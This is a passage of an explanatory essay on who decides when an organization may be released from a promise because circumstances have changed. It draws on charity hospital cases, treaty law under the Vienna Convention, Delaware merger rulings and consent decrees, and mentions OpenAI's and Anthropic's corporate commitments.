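# Who decides that circumstances have changed: neutral adjudication and self-certified release from organizational promises

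## What a changed-circumstances claim is and who may decide it

An organization makes a changed-circumstances claim when it argues that facts have changed so much since it made a promise that it should no longer have to keep it, or should be free to change it. Hospitals, charities, companies and states make such claims, and in recent years AI companies have made them about their founding purposes and safety pledges. The promisor is whoever made the promise and now asks for release, and the beneficiary is whoever the promise serves, whether or not they can enforce it.

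In an ordinary case from New York, Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a charity founded in 1869, had committed itself in its certificate of incorporation to running a hospital and a school for postgraduate medical training. In 1999 its board concluded that the hospital could not survive on its own. The board voted to sell the site to a cancer center and a real estate developer for $41 million, close the hospital, and spend the money on outpatient clinics in poorer neighborhoods. Under New York law, a charity needs a court's approval to sell substantially all of its assets. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Judge Bernard Fried heard thirteen days of evidence and refused to approve the sale.

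Fried accepted that hospital economics had worsened. Fewer patients were staying overnight, Congress had cut Medicare payments in 1997, private insurers were paying less, and the hospital's finance chief had forecast losses of between $3.4 million and $6.4 million for the year. But he found no reasoned determination by the board that the hospital was unable to continue, and two other hospital groups had offered to keep it open.

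### Four questions inside one claim

"Circumstances have changed" sounds like a single statement of fact. It is really four questions, and a promisor needs a good answer to each:

1. Change: did the facts change?
2. Coverage: was the change outside what the promise already allowed for? The promise may contain an escape clause, a term that names conditions under which the promisor may relax it, or the promisor may have seen the change coming and promised anyway.
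3. Cause: did the promisor bring the change about, or pass up chances to avoid it?
4. Relief: what follows? Full release is one possibility. A smaller promise, a delay or a payment may be enough.

A California regulation comes close to this list. The state's attorney general usually attaches conditions when consenting to the sale of a nonprofit hospital. The owner may later ask to amend them, but only on the basis of a change in circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen when the attorney general acted. The owner must describe the change, show that the amendment is consistent with the original consent, and describe its efforts to avoid needing the amendment. The attorney general must then give public notice, hold a public meeting if anyone asks within seven days, and decide within 90 days of receiving a complete request.

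A letter written under this regulation, Mission Community Hospital's *Request to Amend 2010 Conditions to Approval of Sale* (2016), shows how uneven the answers can be. The owner of this Los Angeles hospital had to provide a minimum amount of free care to poor patients each year. It asked to cut that minimum by 75 percent because the Affordable Care Act had given so many of those patients insurance. The letter's evidence of change is persuasive, since the hospital discharged 79 percent fewer indigent inpatients in 2015 than in 2013.

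The request is much weaker on coverage. Congress had passed the Act almost six months before the attorney general set the condition, so the hospital's lawyer had to argue that people foresaw the reform but not its full effect. The condition also expressly required the owner to make up any shortfall in a year's free care by paying the difference to another nonprofit for direct medical care. The lawyer quoted that term but did not discuss it. The passage on efforts to avoid the request is three sentences long and does not name any. On relief, *Mission Community Hospital's Request to Amend Condition XI* (Barankin, 2016), the attorney general's reply, put the 2015 minimum at $2,379,034 and the care actually provided at $1,174,476. A 75 percent cut would have reduced the minimum to about $595,000, roughly half of what the hospital was already giving.

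The promisor could have written that letter honestly and still be a poor judge of its own claim. Outsiders can check whether the number of uninsured patients fell, so a promisor has little room to misstate it. But coverage, cause and relief depend on the promisor's own foresight, conduct and needs, and it gains from answering all three questions in its own favor.

The Manhattan board is a good example. Its financial adviser stood to earn one percent of the deal's value if a sale closed, and two board members did not know that. The adviser described an offer from the hospital network Continuum as an investment of up to $10 million and left out Continuum's guarantee against all losses for five years. A second group, Lenox Hill, had offered at least $3 million a year for at least ten years. The board had spent $9.4 million of its cash reserves to pay off low-interest bonds early while its president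 was speaking of "doomsday scenarios", and it never answered a long complaint from its doctors about mismanagement. Continuum's plan would have required the existing directors to resign. Fried thought the board had confused preserving the hospital with preserving itself. In his view, a charity should turn away from its central mission only as a "carefully chosen option of last resort".

### From self-certification to neutral adjudication

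Self-certification means that the promisor decides whether the conditions for its own release are met. In neutral adjudication, someone independent of the promisor hears evidence, decides the claim, and gives reasons. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

One arrangement is notice with a right to object, in which the promisor announces what it intends to do and others have a set time to contest it before it takes effect. Another is approval by an internal body, such as a board committee or a trust with a role in the company's governance. How much this approval adds depends on who appoints the body's members, who can remove them, and whether they see anything that management did not prepare. A third is later review, in which the promisor may stop performing at once but is liable if a reviewer afterwards rejects its claim, whereas under prior approval it must keep the promise until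 a reviewer releases it.

Prior approval protects the beneficiary only if the promisor keeps performing until the decision is made. The Manhattan hospital ended its residency program and applied to close before it went to court. If the plan had run on schedule, Fried observed, he would have been ruling on a hospital that had already closed, and a refusal could hardly have reopened it.

Something like this happened in Petaluma, California, where the hospital operator Providence bought the town's hospital in 2021 and committed to keeping its birthing center open for at least five years, as the local broadcaster KRCB reported. In December 2022 Providence announced that it would close the center, citing falling birth rates and trouble finding doctors and anesthesia staff. The purchase agreement required the local health district's consent to a closure. According to Providence's own account, the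 district's board heard from the public, refused, and asked for more work on ways to reopen the unit. Providence still suspended the service in May 2023. The dispute ended with an amendment, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence to pay $12M as plan to reopen birthing center fizzles*, under which Providence put $12.3 million into local health services and the district released it from the rest of the commitment. The district was independent of Providence, but it was also the other party to the contract and had its own stake in the decision, so its refusal was not a neutral ruling.

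A promisor's superior knowledge of its own business is a reason to hear its evidence on a changed-circumstances claim, but a much weaker reason to let it decide the claim, particularly the questions of cause and relief. There is still a serious argument for leaving the decision with the promisor, because it knows its business best and a slow review can be ruinous for an organization that is losing money every month. The argument has particular force in AI. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the companies know their models better than anyone, so society has to work with them.

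### Where each kind of promise goes for a decision

Who decides depends mostly on the legal form of the promise. If it is a contract, a court or an arbitrator usually decides, and the other party has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. If it is a charitable purpose, a court decides and the attorney general represents the public. If it is a statutory duty, a regulator normally decides. The Manhattan hospital, for example, needed the state health department's permission to close as well as the court's permission to sell. One organization can therefore face several forums over a single plan, and each may ask a different question. The health department wanted a business plan for the new clinics, while the court wanted to know why the hospital had to close.

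A public pledge often has no forum to rule on it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* notes. Critics could accuse the company of abandoning them but could do little more. A pledge gets a forum when somebody writes it into a contract, a charter or a statute.

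Charitable purposes have an official guardian because a charity for the sick of New York, unlike a private trust, has no named beneficiaries who can sue a bad trustee. English common law gave this role to the Crown's senior lawyer, and American state attorneys general inherited it. Under a draft restatement of charity law in The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, the attorney general may investigate, obtain documents, issue subpoenas, join any court case that affects charitable assets, and ask a court for relief, but may not replace the trustees' judgment on matters within their discretion. The attorney general can bring a case, but the court decides it. In many situations no one else can act. NAAG (2021), the national association of these offices, gives the example of a nonprofit hospital's sale, where only the attorney general can ensure that the proceeds keep serving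 the community.

The attorney general's role varies. In Manhattan the attorney general was a party and argued against the sale, and Fried made the ruling. In California the attorney general decides on a hospital sale and its conditions. Nonprofit Quarterly counts California among 20 states where an attorney general or another agency can intervene in such sales. Much of the work never reaches a decision. NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101* explains that the offices may settle with a charity in return for changes, reporting or monitoring. Sometimes they wait. When the Manhattan doctors sued in May 1999 to stop the sale, the attorney general's office told the court by letter that it was too early to take a position. The letter did not signal approval, and the office opposed the sale a few months later.

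### When a body has judged a claim

An official's involvement therefore doesn't reliably show that anyone has examined the promisor's reasons. A body should count as having judged a changed-circumstances claim only if it was independent of the promisor, was asked whether conditions had changed enough, had evidence other than the promisor's own account, and gave a reasoned finding. Such a finding is a merits finding, as opposed to a decision on timing, standing or procedure.

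Fried's ruling passes the test, although the statute he applied did not mention changed circumstances. It directed him to consider whether the terms of the sale were fair and whether the sale would promote the charity's purposes. But the hospital based its case on changed circumstances, and he ruled on whether they justified giving up the mission. He also had evidence well beyond the board's version. The board's secretary had summarized a meeting with twenty protesting doctors in one page of minutes, but under a court order the hospital produced 26 pages of staff notes.

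The California refusal fails, although the regulation gave an independent office the right question to decide. In a one-page letter in 2016, Barankin denied the request, calculated that the hospital owed $1,204,558 to another nonprofit, and asked for proof of payment. The letter does not address whether the fall in uninsured patients was foreseeable or large enough to matter, and its figure for the free care the hospital gave comes from the hospital's own annual filing. The office turned the hospital down again in April 2018, in *Mission Community Hospital's Request to Amend Condition XI* (Cordero, 2018). The hospital stayed bound, which matters a good deal for the patients, but another hospital with the same argument would learn from the 2016 letter only that the request had been denied.

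Most of the claims this test applies to come from two AI companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. In *Our structure*, OpenAI justifies the change by the need to raise capital for the mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in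 OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is also a PBC, and it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. NPR reports that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. In 2026 the company revised its safety framework, the published policy on what risks it will test for and what safeguards it will apply.

OpenAI's founding mission is a charitable purpose, so attorneys general and courts have a recognized role in policing it. Anthropic's safety commitments look more like public pledges, and experts told Boston 25 News that the governance structure described in the company's stock-market filing gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

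## Treaty law: notice, objection and dispute settlement

States have long claimed that changed circumstances release them from treaties, usually with no court that could require both sides to appear. The doctrine behind these claims, *rebus sic stantibus* (Latin for "things standing thus"), holds that a treaty may lose its force when the circumstances on which it rests disappear. Some such rule is needed because a treaty can outlast those circumstances by decades. But a state that wants to escape a treaty can nearly always point to something that has changed.

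### Why states distrusted self-declared release

After the Crimean War, the 1856 Treaty of Paris barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping war fleets or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. In October 1870, while France was losing a war against Prussia, the Russian chancellor Alexander Gorchakov sent the other powers a circular announcing that Russia no longer considered itself bound by those clauses. He argued that others had already departed from the treaty and that ironclad warships had made Russia's undefended coast more vulnerable.

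Britain objected to the method more than to the aim. The powers met in London in January 1871, and Russia joined the others in signing a declaration. *Second report on the law of treaties* (Waldock, 1963) summarizes it as denying that a state may release itself from a treaty, or modify it, without the consent of the other parties. Two months later the powers agreed to drop the Black Sea clauses, as Russia wanted, but only after Russia had conceded in writing that its own announcement had not been enough.

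Requiring consent protects the beneficiary, but the rule has a flaw. Humphrey Waldock was preparing draft rules for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. His predecessor, Gerald Fitzmaurice, regarded the 1871 declaration as still good law, but Waldock thought this came close to begging the question. A rule against leaving a binding treaty without consent assumes that the treaty still binds, which is what the claimant disputes. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) added that a consent rule lets the objecting state decide whether the law takes effect, just as unilateral release lets the claimant decide. Waldock's own practical worry was that a state might assert a legal ground as a pretext, "constituting itself the judge of the validity of its own assertion".

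The United States did something close to that in 1941. The International Load Line Convention of 1930 limited how deeply merchant ships could be loaded. The war in Europe was straining the supply of shipping, and President Franklin Roosevelt's administration wanted American ships to carry more. The acting attorney general, Francis Biddle, advised that the convention assumed peacetime trade, that those conditions no longer existed, and that an affected state had a right to suspend it. Roosevelt suspended it by proclamation in August 1941, before the United States had entered the war. The following year, the legal scholar Herbert Briggs criticized the opinion for treating the doctrine as allowing a state to release itself unilaterally.

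Biddle had a plausible factual case, since much of the world's merchant shipping was by then at war. But he was the lawyer for the government that had made the promise, and nobody outside that government ruled on his reasoning. The episode is therefore a clear example of self-certification.

States have often said that a state claiming release from a treaty because of changed circumstances needs more than its own word, sometimes while making such a claim themselves. In the *Free Zones* case of 1932, France argued that changed circumstances had ended old customs arrangements on its border with Switzerland. Yet Waldock reports that France also told the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, that a treaty lapses on this ground only once an agreement or a competent judge has recognized the change. When China denounced an 1865 treaty with Belgium, Belgium replied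 that China should have sought a revision through the League or a ruling from the court. According to the International Law Commission, national courts had often accepted the doctrine of changed circumstances in principle but had always rejected the claim before them.

### The conditions for release

The Commission's draft became the basis of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. Under Article 62, a state may not rely on changed circumstances unless it meets all of the following conditions.

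- The circumstances existed when the parties made the treaty, and the change in them is fundamental.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

A state cannot use Article 62 to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of an obligation to another party.

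The article covers change, coverage, cause and relief, but it treats cause narrowly. Waldock had proposed to disqualify any state whose acts or omissions had caused the change or substantially contributed to it. The final text disqualifies a state only if the change resulted from its own breach. A state that lawfully helped to bring about the change can still make the claim, though the claim may fail on other conditions.

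The article allows a state to terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty, but does not provide for a tribunal to substitute a lighter obligation. Under Article 44, a state can drop individual clauses only if they are separable and were not essential to the other side's consent. Waldock gives a German example from the 1920s. Bremen had obtained land from Prussia on terms that restricted its use as a fishing port, and later asked for release from the restrictions alone. The court refused because Prussia would not have handed over the land without them.

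Drafters also disagreed about whether a promisor's change of mind could count as a change of circumstances. Waldock's text excluded changes of policy. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to say so expressly, while others thought an absolute ban went too far, citing an alliance that no longer made sense to either side after one government had radically changed its political alignment. The Commission left the ban out and trusted the general conditions to stop abuse. A reviewer applying Article 62 therefore has to separate outside events from the claimant's new preferences without an express rule for doing so.

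### From notice to conciliation

Articles 65 to 68 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out what a state must do to make the claim. It must first notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do about the treaty and why. A speech or press statement is not enough. Waldock noticed that governments sometimes threatened in parliament or in the newspapers to end a treaty, and he wanted a formal act addressed to the other side.

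The claimant must then wait at least three months after the others receive the notice, except in cases of special urgency. Waldock proposed the three-month minimum in 1963 and left the Commission to judge whether it was long enough. He suggested that a grave breach by the other party might justify a shorter period. For comparison, OpenAI's agreement with California includes a 21-day notice.

If nobody objects, the claimant may go ahead by sending the other parties a formal instrument. No one has to find that circumstances changed, so a weak claim succeeds if the other parties are indifferent or inattentive.

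If a party objects, the parties choose a means of settlement from Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which lists negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement and other peaceful means. If they have found no solution within twelve months of the objection, any party may ask the Secretary-General of the United Nations to start conciliation under an annex to the Convention. Each side appoints two conciliators, and those four choose a chair. A state may revoke its notice or terminating instrument at any time before it takes effect. Some governments worried that other states might already have adjusted their plans, but the Commission thought it more important to encourage states to change their minds.

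The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) can supply real dates for this timetable, from Hungary's attempt to leave a dam treaty. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a linked system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube. After intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work on its side in 1989 and then abandoned the works at Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, known as Variant C, which would divert the river on Czechoslovak territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May.

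The Vienna Convention did not apply directly, because both states had ratified it only after making the 1977 treaty. Suppose that it had applied, and that Czechoslovakia had objected on 1 June:

| Date | Step under the Convention |
|---|---|
| 19 May 1992 | Czechoslovakia receives Hungary's notice and reasons |
| 1 June 1992 | Czechoslovakia objects, and the parties must seek a settlement |
| 19 August 1992 | The three-month minimum ends; without an objection, Hungary could now terminate |
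| 1 June 1993 | Twelve months have passed since the objection, and Hungary requests conciliation |
| 29 September 1993 | The time for the two sides and their conciliators to complete the commission runs out |
| 29 September 1994 | The commission's report is due, if it was complete a year earlier |

Hungary would have waited more than two years for a conciliation report. Czechoslovakia began damming the Danube on 23 October 1992, seven months before either state could have requested conciliation, and Articles 65 to 68 give nobody the power to order a halt while the procedure runs. Instead, Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's side of the project, agreed in April 1993 to take the case to the International Court of Justice. The Court gave judgment in September 1997.

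### A procedure without a judge

These articles do not require a state to get a court's approval before leaving a treaty. Article 65 sets out a procedure but does not provide for a judge. Article 66 lets either side take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if it concerns peremptory norms, the few rules of international law that no treaty may override. A dispute over changed circumstances goes to conciliation. One state can start that process without the other's agreement, but the conciliation commission's report does not bind either state, even on the facts.

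A court or arbitrator can issue a binding decision only if the parties have consented to it separately from the Article 65 procedure. The treaty may contain a clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitrator, and Article 65 leaves such clauses intact. The parties may also agree on a court after the dispute has begun, as Hungary and Slovakia did. Some treaties instead contain a self-judging clause, for example on national security.

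The notice requirement also has a gap. Under Article 65(5), a state that never gave notice can still raise changed circumstances when another party demands performance or alleges a violation. The International Law Commission accepted that a state might do so for the first time in front of a tribunal. Article 45 gives some protection against opportunism, because a state loses the claim if it learned of the facts and then agreed that the treaty should continue or acquiesced in this by its conduct. Still, a promisor can stop performing first and explain afterwards. That is closer to later review than to prior approval, and there may be no review if no tribunal has jurisdiction.

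The drafters knew they were leaving open the question of who decides. Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote two reports for the Commission in the 1950s before Fitzmaurice took over, wanted compulsory jurisdiction over several kinds of dispute about whether a treaty was valid in the first place. Waldock called compulsory adjudication the ideal solution, but states had resisted it at the 1958 Geneva conference on the law of the sea, and he did not think the Commission could adopt it.

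Fitzmaurice had found an indirect way to press both sides to use a tribunal. A state whose claim was disputed had to offer to submit it to one, or the treaty stayed in force. If the other party did not accept the offer, the claimant could suspend performance. On most other grounds it could then end the treaty six months later, but for changed circumstances Fitzmaurice allowed only suspension.

Waldock kept the idea but loosened it by letting the claimant offer inquiry, mediation or conciliation instead of a court. If the other party accepted, the treaty stayed in force until the process ended, unless the parties or the reviewing body allowed a temporary suspension. If the other party refused or did not answer within three months, its objection lapsed and the claimant could act.

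This arrangement needs no court with power over unwilling states, because a promisor that refuses outside review remains bound and a beneficiary that refuses it loses its veto. Waldock conceded, however, that the parties might fail to agree on who should sit on the reviewing body. Mediation may also produce no finding on the merits. The Commission did not keep the arrangement in its final draft.

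In 1963 some members of the Commission strongly favored sending disputes to the International Court of Justice if the parties could not agree on another method. Others replied that states had just concluded conventions on the law of the sea and on diplomatic and consular relations without accepting compulsory jurisdiction, and that it was unrealistic to expect them to accept it here. Governments that commented on the draft split in much the same way. All of them wanted safeguards against arbitrary claims, but several thought the draft already went as far as states would accept.

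In 1966 the International Law Commission settled for notice, a waiting period and the peaceful means of settlement listed in the UN Charter, calling this the "highest measure of common ground" available. It admitted that the parties might still reach deadlock, and that each government would then have to "appreciate the situation and to act as good faith demands". That comes close to handing the decision back to the promisor. At the Vienna conference, states added a conciliation procedure in Article 66, but they did not give anyone the power to decide a disputed changed-circumstances claim without the parties' further consent.

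### How courts have handled actual claims

Britain and Iceland had given that consent in advance. In a 1961 agreement, Britain accepted a 12-mile Icelandic fishing zone. Iceland undertook to give six months' notice of any further extension, and either state could take a dispute over an extension to the International Court of Justice. In 1972 Iceland extended the zone to 50 miles. It said that growing exploitation of the fishing grounds had changed the circumstances, and that the 1961 agreement, including the promise to go to court, no longer bound it. Iceland did not appear at the hearings.

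In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the Court treated Article 62 as in many respects a statement of existing customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. It then considered whether the alleged change, heavier fishing, had transformed the promise Iceland was trying to escape at that stage, which was to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The Court held that it had not, because a dispute over an extended zone was exactly the sort the parties had agreed to submit.

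Britain had also argued more broadly that the doctrine gives a state only the right to call for termination and, if the other side disputes the call, to have a competent body decide. The Court did not have to settle this for treaties in general, because the 1961 agreement already named a forum. The judgment concerned only jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether conditions at sea justified release from the rest of the agreement. In practice, it meant that a promisor could not use the disputed claim to remove the body appointed to judge it.

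The Danube case went much further into the merits. Hungary argued that the political system behind the 1977 treaty had disappeared, both countries had moved to market economies, the project had become less profitable, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced. The International Court of Justice found that the political conditions and economic system of 1977 had mattered but were not an essential basis of consent, because the treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation. The project might have become less profitable, but the record did not show a fall large enough to transform the parties' obligations. The Court also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty's articles on water quality and nature protection allowed the parties to adapt the works by agreement.

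A promise with its own means of adjustment is harder to escape through a general doctrine, because the promisor is expected to try those means first. Hungary, however, needed Czechoslovakia's cooperation to make any adjustment. It complained that Czechoslovakia had refused to negotiate, but the Court found that neither side alone was to blame for the failure to agree. Czechoslovakia would not suspend its works during environmental studies, and Hungary would not proceed without a suspension.

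The Court also found that Hungary had helped to make fruitful negotiation harder by stopping work in 1989. Hungary's own breach had led to the Czechoslovak diversion, so it could not cite the diversion as a reason for ending the treaty. The judges voted fourteen to one that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works, and eleven to four that its 1992 notice had not ended the treaty.

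The Court also held, by ten votes to five, that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to put the diversion into operation. Czechoslovakia had taken between 80 and 90 percent of the Danube's water for its own use before returning it to the river, which was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. Its response had to be proportionate even though Hungary's changed-circumstances claim had failed. The Court told both countries to negotiate in good faith and, unless they agreed otherwise, to compensate each other.

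Hungary had also pleaded necessity. The Court said that an emergency might excuse a state from liability for not performing a treaty, but could not end the treaty. The duty to perform would return when the emergency passed. The same distinction between a temporary excuse and permanent release applies to any promisor that says it faces a crisis, though the two are often requested together.

A year later a company, rather than a state, put a changed-circumstances claim before a court. The European Community had an agreement with Yugoslavia that gave Yugoslav goods favorable tariffs and required six months' notice of termination. In November 1991, as Yugoslavia broke apart in war, the Council of the European Communities suspended the tariff concessions almost at once. Racke, a German firm that imported wine from Serbia, challenged the higher duty it had to pay.

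In *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1998), the European Court of Justice allowed the importer to argue that the suspension broke customary international law. But the judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error of assessment, because the rules on changed circumstances are complex and partly imprecise. They found no such error, since the agreement had assumed peace in Yugoslavia and institutions able to carry out cooperation across its territory, and the Council could reasonably conclude that neither still existed.

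Racke got further than most beneficiaries do, since it obtained a reasoned judgment even though it had no part in making the treaty. But the test was deferential. Under manifest-error review, a court can uphold a promisor's decision that it would not have made itself. Outsiders can challenge the decision, but the promisor starts with a large advantage on exactly the questions where self-interest is likely to affect its judgment.

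### Whether the procedure is customary law

The two courts also disagreed about procedure. If Articles 65 to 67 restate customary law, they apply even where the Vienna Convention does not. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice noted that both parties accepted the articles as at least generally reflecting custom, and added that they contain procedural principles based on a duty to act in good faith. In *Racke*, the European Court of Justice held that the specific procedural requirements of Article 65 are not part of customary law. The Community and its member states had announced that they would take measures against parties that broke a ceasefire. The court upheld the suspension, although those announcements may have fallen short of the formal notice Article 65 requires.

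The two courts do conflict, but less than they appear to. The International Court quoted its own earlier opinion that the length of notice and consultation depends on the case and that the parties should settle it through good-faith negotiation. It did not say that custom always requires three months. Its position is therefore compatible with the view in *Racke* that custom contains no fixed form or minimum period. The courts are harder to reconcile on whether a claimant must consult before acting, because the European judges stressed earlier warnings but did not make negotiation a condition of the suspension.

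Neither ruling is especially strong authority on the point. Hungary and Slovakia agreed about the status of the articles, so the International Court did not have to decide it. The European Court did rule on the question, but as a regional court reviewing a regional institution under a deferential standard.

Hungary's six days' notice also mattered less to the judgment than its fame suggests. The Court called the termination premature mainly because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until the diversion in October 1992, and Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovak acts either when it gave notice or when the notice was due to take effect. The changed-circumstances claim failed separately under Article 62, so a longer notice would not have saved it.

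## Domestic law: permission beforehand or judgment afterwards

A state can often leave a treaty without a court ruling on its reasons. Within a single country, a court can usually hear the dispute, and it matters a good deal whether the promisor has to go to court before it stops performing.

Under later review, a promisor can stop performing without first getting permission, and a court examines its claim that circumstances have changed only if somebody sues. If the court accepts the claim, the promisor has been free since the day it stopped. If the court rejects it, the promisor has been in breach since that day and owes damages, or sometimes has to perform after all. Under prior approval, a promisor that stops before it gets permission commits a violation even if its claim was good.

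Ordinary contracts mostly work by later review. Court orders, regulators' orders and restricted charitable gifts mostly work by prior approval.

### Changed circumstances as a defense

Contract law has two general defenses for a promisor whose circumstances have changed. Impracticability applies when an event has made performance impossible or extremely burdensome, as when a fire destroys a hall that the owner agreed to rent out. Frustration of purpose applies when the promisor could still perform but an event has destroyed the purpose of the bargain. For either defense, both sides must have assumed when they made the contract that the event would not happen, and the promisor must not have caused it. Neither defense applies merely because the deal has become unprofitable.

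The English case *Krell v. Henry* (1903) reached court in the usual way. Henry had rented rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession did not take place on the agreed days, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. When Krell sued, Henry argued that he was excused because the procession had not taken place, and the court agreed. Henry did not need permission to withhold the payment, but he risked losing the lawsuit.

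Because changed circumstances are a defense, the promisor has to prove them, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This gives the beneficiary some protection, since the promisor usually holds the records. But the beneficiary has to start the case, and to do that it needs to know that the promisor has stopped performing, and it needs standing and money for lawyers.

### Two buyers that tried to leave a merger

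Months can pass between the signing of a merger agreement and the closing of the deal, so the agreement usually lets the buyer withdraw if the company it is buying suffers a "material adverse effect". The buyer is the promisor, and it is also the first to judge whether the effect is bad enough to justify withdrawing. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the leading American court for company disputes, reached opposite results in two rulings on such clauses.

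On 1 January 2001 Tyson Foods, the largest American chicken distributor, agreed to buy IBP, the largest beef distributor, for $30 a share. A severe winter then hurt both companies. In late March Tyson terminated the agreement by letter and at the same time sued IBP, alleging fraud. IBP asked the court to make Tyson complete the purchase. In *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine, applying New York law, ruled for IBP after a two-week trial.

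IBP's operating earnings in the first quarter of 2001 were 64 percent lower than a year earlier. Strine thought a full year at that level would have mattered to a reasonable buyer, but that a buyer with a long-term strategy should care about earning power over years rather than months. IBP's earnings had always swung with the supply of cattle. Analysts expected between $1.50 and $1.74 a share for 2001 and at least $2.33 for 2002, and IBP had averaged $1.85 in the weak years from 1996 to 1998. Tyson offered no expert evidence of a lasting loss of value, and its own investment bank still thought $30 a fair price.

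Tyson's conduct also counted against it. During the bidding it had known that the beef business was heading into a downturn and that there was accounting fraud at an IBP subsidiary, but it still raised its offer by $4 a share. When Tyson publicly explained why it was terminating the deal, it did not mention a material adverse effect. Strine found that Tyson had "buyer's regret", and that its lawyers began working on legal grounds for termination after its founder had decided to abandon the deal.

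Even so, Strine called himself "confessedly torn". The clause was broad and the precedents pointed both ways, so he had to decide which side should bear the uncertainty. He required the buyer to make a strong showing, and that burden of proof may well have decided the case.

A party that wrongly leaves a contract normally pays damages, but any figure here would have been enormous and speculative, so Strine ordered Tyson to go through with the merger. According to a later Delaware court opinion, he left open whether Tyson also owed money for the delay.

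The second case began in April 2017, when the German drug company Fresenius Kabi agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. In the first quarter after signing, Akorn's operating income was 84 percent lower than a year earlier. In the next quarter it was 89 percent lower, and by the end of 2017 Akorn was making an operating loss. Anonymous letters alleged that Akorn was breaking regulatory rules. Fresenius used its contractual right of access to investigate and found serious problems with the integrity of Akorn's data. It terminated the agreement on 22 April 2018, and Akorn sued to force the sale through.

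In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, Laster (2018) ruled for Fresenius on 1 October after a five-day trial with 1,892 exhibits and sixteen live witnesses. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in December (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018). According to a note on the case by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018), it was probably the first time a Delaware court had let a buyer terminate a merger agreement on this ground.

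The main difference from IBP was the cause of the decline. New competitors had entered the market for Akorn's three top products, and Akorn had lost an important contract. Its chief executive knew of no reason the competitors would withdraw. The decline had already lasted a year, and analysts had cut their estimates of Akorn's earnings for 2018 to 2020 by more than 60 percent, compared with 11 to 15 percent for similar companies.

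That comparison mattered because, under the contract, Fresenius had accepted the risk of changes affecting the whole industry, unless they hit Akorn disproportionately. Akorn blamed "industry headwinds", but Laster found that its problems were specific to its own products and that, in any case, it had suffered far more than its peers.

Akorn also argued that Fresenius could not complain of risks it had known about, or could have discovered, before signing. Laster refused to add that condition, because the parties had divided the risks themselves in the contract and could have included it. A foreseen change can therefore count as grounds for release under a contract, although it does not under the law of treaties.

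Laster took seriously the theory that Fresenius merely regretted the deal, and he found some evidence for it. For about a week in February 2018, Fresenius even pursued an antitrust strategy that breached its own obligations, before reversing course. A selfish motive did not defeat the claim, because Fresenius had proved the facts it required. Fresenius had also asked Akorn for explanations and kept working toward the merger while it investigated.

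A court can divide the burden of proof between the parties instead of placing it all on the promisor. Laster assumed that Fresenius, the buyer, had to prove its whole case, but he preferred to have each side prove the part that helps it. The buyer would prove a material decline, and the seller would then have to prove that the cause fell within an exception. If the seller did so, the buyer would have to prove that the seller had suffered more than its peers.

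Akorn's agreement ended, Laster held, on the day of Fresenius's notice. The court confirmed a release that the promisor had already given itself.

### Asking a court to change its own order

A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. A party that breaks one can face sanctions for contempt of court as well as a claim for damages, so a promisor that wants out has to ask the court first. In federal courts it does so under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows relief when applying an order in the future "is no longer equitable".

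The leading case began in 1971, when inmates awaiting trial sued over conditions at a Boston jail. The county agreed in a consent decree to build a new jail with single cells. In 1985, with the jail population rising and construction late, the inmates asked for a larger building. The trial court allowed more cells as long as each held one person. Four years later the sheriff asked the court for permission to put two men in some of the cells. He argued that detainees would otherwise go to jails farther from their families and lawyers, where they might share cells in worse conditions.

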